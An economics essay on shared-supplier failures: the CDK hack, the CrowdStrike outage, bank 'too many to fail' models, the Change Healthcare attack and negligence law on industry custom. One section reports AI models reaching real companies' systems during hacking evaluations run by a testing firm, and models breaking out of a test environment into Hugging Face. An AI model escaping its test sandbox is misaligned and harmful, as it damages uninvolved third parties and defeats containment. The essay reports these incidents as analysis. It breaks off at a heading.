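In June 2024 hackers attacked CDK Global. Nearly 15,000 North American car dealerships used its software to record sales, arrange loans and book repairs. CDK shut its systems down, and many dealers worked on paper until early July.

Public companies own hundreds of these dealerships, and their statements to investors allow a rough comparison. AutoNation, which relied on CDK, estimated that the outage cut its earnings for the quarter by about $1.50 a share. Penske Automotive used CDK's main system only in its truck dealerships, so most of its business avoided the direct effects. Most of Asbury Automotive's dealerships used CDK, but its Koons dealerships, bought six months earlier, used other software and kept working with little interruption.

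The Asbury case is the cleaner of the two because AutoNation and Penske sell different mixes of brands in different places. But it mainly shows who was hurt, and gives little evidence of where the business went. Many people who wanted a car in late June could wait until July, and industry forecasters expected a good part of the lost sales to return that way. A delayed sale costs a dealer some money without benefiting its competitors.

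The dealerships that escaped had not necessarily been careful either. Koons ran different software because its previous owner had chosen it. If many buyers had moved to Koons, they would have rewarded a difference that had little to do with how well any dealer had prepared. Inherited differences like this could give an industry some protection, but a rival that copied Koons would learn to buy from a different vendor, which might be the next to fail.

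After the CrowdStrike update, American Airlines and United recovered within a few days, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update quickly, but airline staff had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta's crew-tracking software then fell far behind on the changes it had to process. Delta blamed CrowdStrike for releasing an update without proper testing. Microsoft, whose Windows software ran on the crashed machines, suggested that Delta had not modernised its systems as its rivals had, which Delta disputed. Whoever was to blame, passengers could see that Delta recovered more slowly from the shared failure than its rivals did. Delta still earned the largest profit of any US airline that year.

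### One testing firm and four AI developers

In 2026 four competing AI developers had security incidents that began at the same supplier. Irregular, a small company in Tel Aviv, tests AI models' hacking ability before their developers release them. Some of its test environments were open to the internet when they should have been isolated, and in a small number of runs, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of real companies unrelated to the tests.

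Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the public disclosures to one issue in one test scenario, whose fictional company happened to share its name with a real web domain. But in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Irregular's customer Anthropic, each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the shared name explains only one of them. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

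Irregular and Anthropic agree that the four companies used the same kind of environment with the same fault in it, which is what matters for competition. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and wrote that either company could have caught it, for instance by checking every route to the internet before a test or watching the logs during it.

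A careful customer could therefore have avoided the failure at a modest price. As far as their statements show, none of the four caught it before July, when each found out in a different way.

| Company | How it learned of the fault | When it made the incidents public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review of past tests, begun on 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
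| Meta | Irregular told it | First week of August |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) gave the date of Irregular's warning in its own statement, and a spokesperson gave Meta's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Irregular gave the date for Google, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). Google's incidents happened in May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google confirmed them after press reports and told reporters that it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

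Anthropic paid for the search, which covered 141,006 test runs, and told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Two days later Irregular warned OpenAI, which thus benefited from Anthropic's checking almost at once without paying for it. This is good for safety, but it weakens selection for caution because a company gains little on its competitors by finding a fault that its supplier then fixes for everyone.

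Anthropic's search was only partly a matter of caution, though. It began two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Irregular had no part in that failure, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests without any customers having to move. The search also missed a case from January, which Anthropic added as its fourth in September, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

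Luck also partly determined which companies had an incident. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate was one in 20,000, a developer that ran 5,000 simulations in the faulty environment would have had only a 22% chance of an incident. Under the nuclear regulator's broad definition, that developer would have failed even without an incident, but outsiders would see a clean record and might attribute it to caution.

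Outsiders also don't know who else used the environment. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular whether any other clients had been affected, but its spokesperson declined to go into details. A commentary in SC Media points out that a buyer of such tests may be unable to find out months later whether its own runs used a faulty set-up. It recommends contracts that require the testing firm to record the set-up for each run and to warn every customer that used a faulty one, even if the fault was found in someone else's test.

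Any competitive effect on the four developers is hard to find. Their customers lost no service, because the tests took place before release. The harm fell on outside companies that may have bought nothing from any of the four. Each developer tried to set itself apart in its public statement. Anthropic listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's at Hugging Face, and Google, in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), stressed that the affected companies had suffered no damage. But a customer who wanted to leave one of the four over its testing would have read about the other three in the same news stories.

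Disclosing early may even have been a disadvantage. Anthropic investigated and published first, and it spent a week in the headlines when there were fewer companies to compare it with. Google appeared seven weeks later, when the story was already familiar. It is unclear whether this lost Anthropic sales or earned it trust, partly because other events in those weeks affected all of these companies.

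The supplier does not seem to have suffered commercially either. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote that they looked forward to further work with Irregular. In September 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that the company was seeking money at more than three times its $450 million valuation of the year before (*Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*). The incidents may have drawn attention to the need for such tests, or investors may have expected demand to grow regardless.

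Irregular's customers had few alternatives. Sundeep Bhimireddy, an AI executive, told CNBC that only a handful of organisations could run security tests at this level, and he named the non-profit METR and Apollo Research as others, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. He added that developers want outsiders to test their models because they don't want to mark their own work. A developer that dropped Irregular and did all its own testing would no longer depend on the supplier, but it would lose the outside check. The developers have instead turned to common standards for such tests.

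### What separates rivals

Who gains or loses depends more on how heavily firms rely on the supplier than on whether they share it. Merck's pigment affected the colour of a few cars, CDK's software handled much of a dealer's daily work, and Irregular's tests did not affect the product that customers paid for. When a failure affects only a minor part of the business, it hardly hurts anyone, so rivals keep their relative positions. They can also keep them after a failure in a central part if no firm has a way around it. Rivals' results differ most when the failure is serious enough to matter and only some firms can work around it.

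The more work a firm delegates to a supplier, the more it depends on that supplier. An outage at an AI supplier would barely affect a payroll firm that uses the supplier only to draft emails, but it would stop one that uses the supplier to calculate every wage. Among rivals that all say they use the same vendor, the careful firm may be the one that uses it for less.

The Philips fire hurt Ericsson more than Nokia partly because spare capacity was scarce and went to whoever asked first. A supplier of faulty software can send the corrected version to every customer, so they don't have to compete for it. But a firm that keeps working still needs spare capacity to serve the customers of those that stopped.

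Suppose each of the five payroll firms serves 10,000 employers at £1,000 a year, and the shared supplier fails once every ten years. Ash's older program keeps working, so Ash avoids the £5 million in compensation that each of the others pays. Its checks and fallback cost £1 million a year, or £10 million over the ten years, so to break even it still has to earn £5 million from customers who switch to it. Each new customer brings in £1,000 a year and costs the usual £800 to serve. If they stay for ten years, Ash earns £2,000 from each and needs 2,500 of them.

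Those 2,500 customers are only one in sixteen of its rivals' 40,000, so that many may well be angry enough to leave. But Ash would have to grow by a quarter in the middle of a crisis. If it has room for only 500, it earns £1 million from them, and its caution has cost £4 million more than it brought in. Keeping enough clerks to serve 2,500 extra employers would fix this, but the clerks would be idle most of the time, and their wages would raise the number of customers Ash needs to gain.

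How much a firm gains by recovering quickly depends on how long the supplier takes to fix the fault. Suppose employers pay their staff monthly, on dates spread evenly across the month. If Ash needs two days to get its old program running, about 7% of its customers miss a payday. If the supplier takes three days to fix the fault, about 10% of the other firms' customers miss one, and hardly anyone will notice that Ash did better. If the supplier takes three weeks, about 70% of the other firms' customers miss one. A quick repair by the supplier therefore protects the public but also reduces the reward for preparing. The reward is larger when the repair depends on each firm's own staff, as it did for the airlines, because a well-run firm can finish days before its rivals.

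Customers then have to be able to act on what they see. Someone buying a phone in 2000 was free to pick a Nokia when the shop had no Ericsson. But a dealer that wanted to leave CDK faced months of moving its records to another system, and a payroll firm's customers may not want to change provider in the middle of a tax year. By the time the contract ends, the outage is long past, and a discount from Cedar may matter more.

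A long outage gives customers time and reason to switch firms, and gives a prepared firm longer to show that it is better. But it also does enough damage to bring in the government, as the 2024 attack on the medical claims processor Change Healthcare did, and government help goes mostly to the firms that could not cope, which reduces the prepared firm's advantage.

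## Rescue when many firms fail at once

Government help after a shared failure can change which type of firm wins in the long run. Without aid, delegating firms that halve together one year in ten grow by 3.3% a year on average, against 5% for careful firms that escape. Suppose the government now makes good part of the delegating firms' losses. The careful firms escaped the failure, so they receive nothing. If delegating firms keep a fraction z of their size in a failure year, their long-run growth factor is

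1.12^0.9 × z^0.1

This equals 1.05 at the rescue threshold, where z is about 0.59. Delegating firms outgrow careful firms again if aid leaves them with more than 0.59 of their size, instead of the 0.50 they would keep without it. Aid would have to replace only about 17% of their loss to do this.

| How often failures come | Size delegating firms must keep | Share of the loss aid must replace |
|---|---|---|
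| One year in ten | 0.59 | 17% |
| Three years in twenty | 0.73 | 46% |
| One year in five | 0.81 | 62% |

A small rescue is enough only where failures are rare. Aid also has to be based on what each firm lost, because a grant to every payroll firm in proportion to its remaining business would not change the firms' relative positions.

Slightly more generous aid gives delegating firms a reason to fail together. When their failures are independent, the firms grow by 5.8% a year as a group, and too few fail at once to trigger government aid. They grow faster than 5.8% if they fail together and aid leaves them with more than about 63% of their size. Economists have studied this incentive mostly in banks.

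### Two banks, two industries and a regulator

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, explain how the "too many to fail" problem can arise even if the regulator cares only about the economy's output. Their model has two banks, two industries and two periods. Each bank takes deposits and lends to one industry, and the borrowers in an industry either all repay or all default. The banks therefore succeed or fail together if they lend to the same industry, and independently if they lend to different ones. Each bank's chance of failing is the same either way.

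The government insures deposits, so when a bank fails after the first period, the regulator pays its depositors. It can then sell the failed bank to the other bank, sell it to outside investors, or bail it out and leave its owners in charge. Outsiders run banks less well than bankers do. A bailout keeps the bankers' skill but brings in no sale money, so the regulator has to find more public money at short notice, which is costly because it means raising taxes or borrowing.

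Suppose each bank has £100 million in deposits and a one in ten chance of failing. A bank that carries on is worth £20 million to its owners in the second period. Outsiders could make only £10 million from it, so they would pay no more than that. Each pound of public money costs the country an extra 50p.

If one of the two banks fails, the survivor buys it for £10 million, matching what outsiders would pay. The bank is worth £20 million to the survivor, so it gains £10 million. If both fail, there is no survivor to sell to. Selling both to outsiders destroys £20 million of value, and raising the remaining £180 million for depositors costs an extra £90 million, for a total cost of £110 million. Bailing out both costs £100 million, so the regulator chooses the bailout.

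The banks can predict this before they lend. The table gives a bank's expected profit in the second period.

| If both banks fail, the regulator | Both lend to the same industry | They lend to different industries |
|---|---|---|
| Sells both to outsiders | £18.0m | £18.9m |
| Bails out both and takes no shares | £20.0m | £19.1m |
| Bails out both and takes half the shares | £19.0m | £19.0m |

A bank that lends to a different industry from its rival has a 9% chance of being the only survivor, which would gain it £10 million. If it lends to the same industry, it loses that chance, but the chance that both banks fail rises by 9 percentage points, from 1% to 10%, and a bailout would then save it £20 million. Both banks therefore lend to the same industry.

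The regulator would like to promise never to bail anyone out. If the banks believed it, they would choose different industries, and the expected cost of failures would fall from £10 million to £9.2 million. But once both banks have failed, keeping the promise costs £10 million more than breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best policy beforehand is no longer the best one when it has to be carried out.

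Acharya and Yorulmazer describe two pressures toward rescue that their model leaves out. Officials with short horizons may rescue banks even when a rescue is not worth the cost, and a regulator may not want the last healthy bank to buy up all its competitors.

When the model is applied to payroll firms, AI suppliers take the place of its two industries. If Cedar and Elm use different suppliers and Elm's breaks down, Cedar can take over Elm's customers cheaply. If they share a supplier and it breaks down, neither can take over the other, but the government may step in. Under the model, the firms therefore have a motive to share a supplier even when another is just as good and costs no more. The model covers only the kind of caution that consists of being independent. It does not explain why a firm would drop its checks, since the banks in the model are equally risky whatever they choose.

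In this model, selection works through the sale of failed firms to a survivor. When all the firms fail together, no survivor is left to buy them, and the rescue money goes to the same firms whose choices led them to fail together.

### Small firms and large ones

Acharya and Yorulmazer also consider a large bank and a small one. The large bank can buy the small one if the small one fails, so it wants to survive when that happens. If the large bank fails, the small one cannot afford to buy it, and the regulator bails out the large bank whether or not the small one also fails. The large bank therefore gains nothing from failing at the same time as the small one.

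The small bank gains a lot from failing at the same time as the large bank, because it then shares in the bailout. If it fails alone, its owners lose everything in the sale to the large bank. The small bank therefore wants to choose the same industry as the large bank, which wants to choose a different one. Neither can make a predictable choice, so in the model each picks an industry at random.

This differs from the more familiar problem of banks that are too big to fail, which a government would rescue even if they failed alone. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Jain and Gupta (1987), who found that American regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. This fits the model, but the regional banks might also have followed the large ones because they thought the large ones knew more about the borrowers, or because managers prefer to fail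 alongside their peers.

If Cedar were ten times the size of Elm, by the same reasoning Elm would be more likely than Cedar to choose its rival's AI supplier. A regulator looking for herding might then learn more from small firms' choices of supplier than from large firms' choices.

In a related model by Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole (2012), banks take on too much short-term debt instead of choosing the same loans. When a shock hits, they can't refinance their projects, and the government is unwilling to let the projects fail, so it makes borrowing cheaper. Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, cite the model among work showing that many small banks can cause such a crisis if they act alike. Cheap borrowing is also hard to limit to particular banks. In Nosal and Ordoñez's version it reaches healthy banks too, so careful firms would get some of it.

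### Whether governments close fewer banks when many are weak

Brown and Dinç, in a paper also titled *Too Many to Fail*, tested the idea on the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies between 1994 and 2000. Of the 210 banks, 164 were privately owned for at least part of the period. Governments took over or closed 40 of these, and other institutions bought another 32. Twelve countries had at least one failure, so the results do not come from a single regional crisis.

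Brown and Dinç measured the health of a bank's rivals by their capital ratio, which is shareholders' equity divided by total assets. They then estimated how likely a government was to take over or close a bank in a given year, allowing for the bank's own health and the chance that someone would buy it first. The rate of government takeovers and closures was about 15 to 40% higher when the other banks' health was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. For example, if governments took over or closed 5% of banks a year where rivals were weak, they would take over or close about 6 or 7% where rivals were strong.

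If the health of other banks only reflected the state of the economy, one would expect the opposite, since governments would have more failing banks to close in bad times. The result also held when Brown and Dinç allowed for growth, inflation, banking crises, loans from the International Monetary Fund and whether a bank was one of the country's three largest. They found no sign that governments held back because other banks had lent to the failing one.

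The effect was stronger for weaker banks. It was also stronger in countries with larger budget deficits, which suggests that governments delayed closures partly to delay paying for them. The banks that governments eventually closed or took over were losing an average of 1.9% of their assets a year, so many had probably made losses for several years before anyone acted.

The effect was also stronger for larger banks. This is weak evidence against Acharya and Yorulmazer's claim about small banks, because every bank in the sample was among the ten largest in its country, and the claim concerns which banks choose to herd, not which ones governments spare. Brown and Dinç leave open whether governments' leniency leads banks to take the same risks as one another.

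They also counted only takeovers and closures, because no reliable records existed of less visible help such as emergency loans. A government can leave a failing bank open without giving it money. Even that can weaken selection, because the bank keeps customers and staff that a better rival could otherwise take.

Acharya and Yorulmazer cite other evidence that regulators judge banks against each other. Kasa and Spiegel studied American bank closures from 1992 to 1997 and found that regulators closed banks that had fallen well behind the industry average, rather than any bank below a fixed standard. Regulators, like the market, would then select as in Alchian's race, where the slowest runner loses however slow the whole field is. When the whole industry does badly, few banks fall far enough below the average to be closed.

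### The attack on Change Healthcare

Acharya and Yorulmazer think their explanation of herding is more specific to banking than others are, because it depends on government subsidies. They do mention cases outside banking. Hungary and the Czech Republic softened new bankruptcy laws that would have made too many firms bankrupt at once. Russian firms that had lost their bank credit in 1992 stopped paying each other, and their unpaid bills grew nearly ninetyfold within six months. The central bank then doubled its direct credit in three months. In each case, though, the firms in trouble had no supplier in common.

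Change Healthcare is a closer test. It passes bills from American doctors, hospitals and pharmacies to insurers and passes the payments back, and about 189,000 medical providers used its software and services. It went offline in February 2024 after hackers broke into its systems. According to the Office of Financial Research (2024), a body within the US Treasury, 94% of hospitals in one survey reported a financial effect, and 55% of doctors in another had used their own money to cover practice costs.

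Aid came from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older Americans, and from UnitedHealth, Change's owner. Medicare advanced providers up to 30 days' worth of their usual payments, interest-free, to be repaid within 90 days according to ACAAI, an association of allergy doctors. CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare, reported paying more than $2.55 billion to over 4,200 hospitals and similar institutions, and $717 million to doctors and suppliers. UnitedHealth began offering interest-free loans nine days after the attack, according to a letter from Senators Wyden and Warren. It had lent $3.3 billion by late March, over 40% of it to hospitals and clinics that serve poorer patients, Carrier Management (2024) reported. Its lending eventually reached about $9 billion.

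Medicare's terms fit the idea of "too many to fail". To qualify, a provider had to declare that this attack had disrupted its claims. A clinic whose own billing system broke down that month would have lost just as much but would not have qualified.

The advances did not closely match hospitals' losses. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues compared the advances with the Medicare income of nearly 4,400 hospitals. McDill (2025), in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program*, reports that only 11% of hospitals received an advance. Recipients' Medicare income had fallen by an average of 66% over six weeks, or about 28 days' worth of income, so an advance of 30 days' worth slightly more than covered the loss. The median recipient got $314,302 more than it had lost, according to Healthcare Dive (2025), but about a third of recipients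 got less than they had lost. Another 312 hospitals lost at least as much as a typical recipient and received nothing. These hospitals were more likely to be small and rural, so smaller firms did worst out of this rescue, even if they may gain from one in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model.

The aid was also worth much less than the rescue threshold because it was a loan. Medicare had recovered over 96% of its money by June 2024. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that in 2025 UnitedHealth was asking some doctors to repay within days and deducting what they owed from their insurance payments. Suppose a hospital would otherwise have borrowed at 8% a year. An interest-free 90-day loan of 30 days' Medicare income would save it about 0.16% of its annual Medicare income, whereas the threshold is aid worth about 9% of a firm's size.

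The losses were also largely delayed payments. *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that recipients' Medicare income rose above 2023 levels in April and May as the late claims went through. A cheap loan would affect selection mainly by keeping providers open that would otherwise have run out of cash. The Office of Financial Research thinks the aid was probably inadequate for small providers, and reports that a few closed or sold themselves to stronger ones. Larger hospitals, which typically hold enough cash for four to ten months, did better.

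### Whether providers with other processors gained

Even a careful provider that used another claims processor could not always avoid the failure, because some insurers accepted claims only through Change. More than a third of Change's clients had also signed contracts that made it their only processor. Change later waived its exclusivity terms, but moving to a new processor takes time and money. In Becker's Hospital Review's *1 year later*, John Riggi of the American Hospital Association says that a backup processor may be expensive and sometimes impractical, because some transactions allow only one registration with each health plan.

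Many providers did escape, though. The median hospital that took no Medicare advance had almost the same Medicare income during the attack as a year earlier. It avoided a cash crisis, but this does not show that it gained on its rivals. Neprash and her colleagues measured income and aid but did not track where patients went. Patients had little reason to move, because the attack disrupted payments to hospitals more than treatment, and few patients choose a hospital by its billing software.

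By September 2024, Change's rival claims processors Waystar, Availity and Inovalon were signing longer contracts with customers who had switched to them during the outage, according to Reuters' *UnitedHealth tech unit's rivals say new, post-hack customers are staying* (2024). Providers were also making deals with several processors instead of one. So competition moved business away from the supplier that failed, and customers became somewhat more cautious. Both effects count against the common-mode argument, but the loss barely affected Change's owner, UnitedHealth, because Change brought in only about 1% of its revenue.

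The Change case only partly supports the fourth premise. The government stepped in because the failure was so large, whereas it would have left a single clinic to cope alone, but the aid was too small and too poorly targeted to reverse anyone's position. A supplier failure that destroyed income instead of delaying it would be a harder test, because loans would leave firms in debt and pressure for grants would grow.

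### Taking shares from the owners

A government can rescue a firm without protecting its owners' investment. In the two-bank example, if the regulator took more than half the shares in bailed-out banks, their owners would keep less than the £10 million they could gain by surviving alone, so the banks would choose different industries.

Acharya and Yorulmazer object that owners with only a small stake have little reason to run a bank well. In their model, owners choose bad projects that benefit them personally unless they hold a large enough share of the profits. If that share is 60%, the regulator can take at most 40%, which leaves the owners with £12 million from a bailout. That is still more than £10 million, so the banks still lend to the same industry. The problem is worse in countries where owners can more easily benefit from bad projects, because they need a larger stake to choose good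 ones.

Taking shares also affects selection less than it affects incentives. If the government rescued Elm and took 40% of its shares, Elm would keep the same customers, staff and AI system. Its owners would be poorer, and investors might hesitate to fund another delegating firm, but delegating firms would have the same market share as if the owners had lost nothing.

### Helping the survivors to buy

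Another option is to spend the money on the firms that didn't fail. In a companion paper that models many banks instead of two, Acharya and Yorulmazer find that the regulator does best by lending to the surviving banks rather than the troubled ones. The survivors can then buy the troubled banks at a discount, so the government needs fewer bailouts and banks have less reason to risk failing together.

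For payroll firms, this would mean lending to Ash instead of compensating Elm. In the earlier calculation, Ash needed 2,500 new customers after a supplier failure to recover the cost of its caution, but it had room for only 500. A government loan for staff and premises could close some of that gap. Unlike an ordinary rescue, the loan would strengthen selection for caution, because the public money would go to firms that had prepared.

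The policy works only if the surviving firms are large enough to take over the lost business. If careful firms had shrunk to a tenth of the market, and the delegating firms then lost half their business, the lost business would be four and a half times the careful firms' size. Even with loans, the careful firms could not hire enough clerks in a month, and the government would have to rescue the delegating firms after all. If every firm failed, as both banks do in the model's worst case, the government would have no survivors to lend to.

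### A government that waits

Nosal and Ordoñez question the earlier models' assumption that the government knows at once whether many firms are in trouble. In a real crisis, firms usually get into trouble one after another. When the first one does, officials may not know whether it is an isolated case, in which a healthy rival could take over the firm, or the start of a wider crisis.

Their simplest example has two firms, here called Cedar and Elm. Suppose Elm runs out of cash. Restarting it costs £1 million and is worth £2 million to the country, and each pound of public money costs £1.50. The government cannot limit its aid to firms that need it, so if it helps Elm, Cedar can collect £1 million too, even if it is healthy. The table gives the country's net gain.

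| | Only Elm is in trouble | Cedar is in trouble too |
|---|---|---|
| Aid at once | £0 | £1 million |
| Wait and see | £1 million | £0.5 million |

If only Elm is in trouble, waiting lets Cedar take it over with private money. If both firms are in trouble, waiting means losing Elm, but the government can still save Cedar once it knows that both are affected. On these figures, the government should wait unless it thinks the chance that both are in trouble is more than two in three.

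If the government waits before giving aid, both firms have a reason to be careful. The firm with less cash runs out first and gets no help, while the other gets aid if the trouble turns out to be general. If Elm keeps £400,000 in reserve, Cedar will want to keep a little more, and then Elm will want to keep more than Cedar. This continues until both firms can pay for their own restart, the same result as if the government could bind itself never to help. In a more realistic version, where luck also affects which firm runs out first, reserves end up between that level and the one firms would choose if they were sure of a rescue.

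In Nosal and Ordoñez's model, the government's delay in helping hurts bank owners, whereas the governments in Brown and Dinç's sample helped owners by putting off the closure of weak banks. Nosal and Ordoñez think the American government's refusal to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 was partly a delay of this kind, since officials hoped that another company would take it over and that the trouble would settle without them.

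Waiting can also restore selection. Suppose Cedar, Dogwood and Elm are the same size and all get into trouble when their supplier fails. If the government rescues only Cedar and Dogwood and lets Elm disappear, the two must keep about 88% of their size for delegating firms as a group to outgrow careful ones, compared with 59% if all three are rescued. This assumes that none of Elm's customers move to Cedar or Dogwood.

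The discipline is stronger in an industry with many firms, because a healthy buyer is then more likely to exist and the government learns more by waiting. It breaks down if one firm is so large that nobody could take it over. The government would have to rescue that firm even if it failed first, so the firm has no reason to limit its risk, and smaller firms can take almost as much risk and still be less likely to fail first. The model also assumes that the government can't keep a firm going with small sums while it finds out more. Nosal and Ordoñez think this is realistic for banks that borrow overnight but less so for other companies, and it is probably less realistic for payroll firms too.

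Common-mode failures from a shared supplier fit the model poorly because their cause and extent are often obvious at once. After the payroll supplier's faulty update, all five firms would fail within hours, and everybody would know why. Medicare likewise did not have to guess whether Change Healthcare's trouble was widespread. Delay is more plausible when a flaw in a shared model surfaces at different firms months apart, as with the rare tax case that Elm got wrong in March and Cedar in June. Officials might well treat the first mistake as Elm's own and decline to rescue it, and they would have reason to suspect the shared model only after the second.

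## Industry custom as the legal standard of care

People harmed by a shared failure can sue. If courts made every delegating firm pay for the damage it caused, careful firms would regain some of the advantage they lose in a joint failure and rescue. But courts often judge a firm partly by what its peers do, much as American regulators judged banks against the industry average and closed those that had fallen behind.

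Most such lawsuits are for negligence. The person suing has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused their injury. The standard of care is the level of care the defendant owed, usually the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. Lawyers often use evidence of the industry's custom to argue about what is reasonable.

Custom can help either side. If most payroll firms skip the recheck, that suggests it is impractical or not worth the money, which helps Elm. If most firms do recheck, a worker who was paid the wrong amount can cite that practice against Elm, which then has to explain why it did less.

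The worker must also show that a recheck would have prevented the loss. Elm could point out that the checkers at Ash and Birch missed the error in the supplier's update, and argue that having its own checkers would have made no difference. Firms without checkers therefore have a defence when a shared failure gets past the firms that have them.

### Tugs without radios

The best-known American case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the loss of two coal barges. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and one barge from each tow sank off New Jersey.

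The weather bureau had broadcast two forecasts that day, and the evening one predicted strong winds. The tugs' masters had their own radio sets on board, but the sets didn't work, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor inspected them. Four other tows had already taken shelter. One master had done so after hearing the morning forecast, and the others followed partly because of his example, so copying can spread caution too. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast.

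Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. The court still held that the tugs without radios were unseaworthy, meaning unfit for their work, because a reliable set was cheap and gave weather warnings the crew could get no other way. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

Lawyers cite the case as proof that a whole industry can be negligent, and a federal court in Wisconsin did so in 2023. But Hand also wrote that there was no custom to overrule, because some tugs had radios and others did not. The court could at least say that the owners who thought a radio necessary were right. On that narrower reading, the one careful company supplied the evidence against its rivals. If competition had already driven it out of business, their negligence would have been harder to prove. Ash's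 older payroll program could provide similar evidence in a suit against Elm, as long as Ash still exists.

### A test for one patient in 25,000

The Washington Supreme Court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen two eye specialists for years about irritation that they blamed on her contact lenses. When one of them first measured the pressure in her eyes, in October 1968, she was 32 and had already lost most of her vision to glaucoma. Expert witnesses for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease.

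A jury found for the doctors, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and ruled on blame itself instead of sending the question to another jury. The judges reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and that a younger patient with glaucoma deserved the same protection as an older one. They quoted Hand and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1903 that usual practice may be evidence of what people ought to do but doesn't determine it.

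The court did not work out what its rule would cost. If the test cost $5, each round of testing would cost about $125,000 for every case it found, which might well be worth paying to save someone's sight. Justice Robert Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. In his view, the court was imposing something close to strict liability, which makes defendants pay even when they are not at fault.

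*Helling* shows that a court can find a practice negligent even when everyone in the field follows it. But the court called the case unique, and the missing precautions in both *Helling* and *Hooper* were cheap, whereas a payroll firm's fallback is expensive. Ash's checks and fallback cost £1 million a year. If they spare Ash one £5 million supplier failure every ten years, they prevent an average of only £500,000 of harm a year. Even judges who ignored custom might find it reasonable for Elm to do without them, unless the workers' losses far exceeded the compensation or the checks also prevented many ordinary mistakes.

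If a court found the whole payroll industry negligent, Ash would be the only firm that owed no damages, and its caution might pay for itself in one year. But the judgment would come after a failure that had already hurt every other firm. If the damages threatened to close them all, the government would have another reason to rescue them.

### How doctors came to set their own standard

In most industries, custom is evidence that a court may reject. American medicine has been the main exception. According to *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024), courts applied this rule to doctors at the start of the twentieth century but later let them set their own standard through their usual practice. Judges doubted that juries could assess medical decisions, and they trusted doctors to put patients ahead of profit. As late as 2017, Wisconsin's highest court upheld a decision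 that customary care need not be scientifically tested or proven effective.

Peters, a law professor who advised on the new standard and supports it, thinks the old one protected outdated treatment. University doctors often told him that it was safer to use discredited methods that other doctors still used than to depart from them. Managers who fail alongside their peers have similar protection, but the custom rule gives it to doctors by law.

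Many states have moved away from that rule. By 2000, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed the standard of a reasonable physician. A 2023 memorandum that Peters cites puts a majority of states in the second group, based on their model jury instructions. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved a new definition, under which doctors must show the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" by similar providers. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shift away from the traditional reliance on customary practice. But no state has to adopt the definition, and the drafters' comments still describe customary practice as usually competent.

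The new rule would help a careful hospital more than the old one did. A hospital that kept human checks after most others had dropped them would be departing from custom under the old rule, but under the new one it could defend itself with evidence that competent doctors still approved of the checks, even if few hospitals paid for them. A hospital that had dropped the checks could no longer rely simply on how many others had done the same.

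Custom can also be hard to prove. Peters notes that expert witnesses often don't know what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. A shared AI supplier might make this easier, since its records would show how many hospitals used its system and how many used it without a second reader.

### Why firms settle on the same practice

A standard of care based on custom tends to preserve whatever most firms already do. Suppose a recheck costs a payroll firm £1 million a year. While most firms recheck, courts treat a firm that doesn't as careless, and it pays an average of £1.5 million a year in damages, so no firm gains by stopping. Once most firms have stopped, courts are more forgiving and the average falls to £500,000. No firm then gains by starting again, and a firm that still rechecks would save £500,000 a year by stopping.

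Custom can therefore either require human review or excuse its absence. A firm that delegates early takes a legal risk, and legal scholars once worried that this would keep doctors from using good AI. The protection for caution is weakest in new tasks, where no custom exists yet, and it disappears if automation saves enough to cover the extra damages. In this example, a firm that saved £2 million by dropping the recheck would drop it at once, and the law would become more lenient as other firms followed.

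The careful firm's legal risk is usually smaller than this suggests, because a court has no reason to blame Ash for rechecking unless the recheck harms someone, perhaps by delaying a pay run until workers miss a rent payment. The risk is greater when a person can overrule the machine, because the person will sometimes overrule a correct result.

### What mock jurors think of overruling an AI

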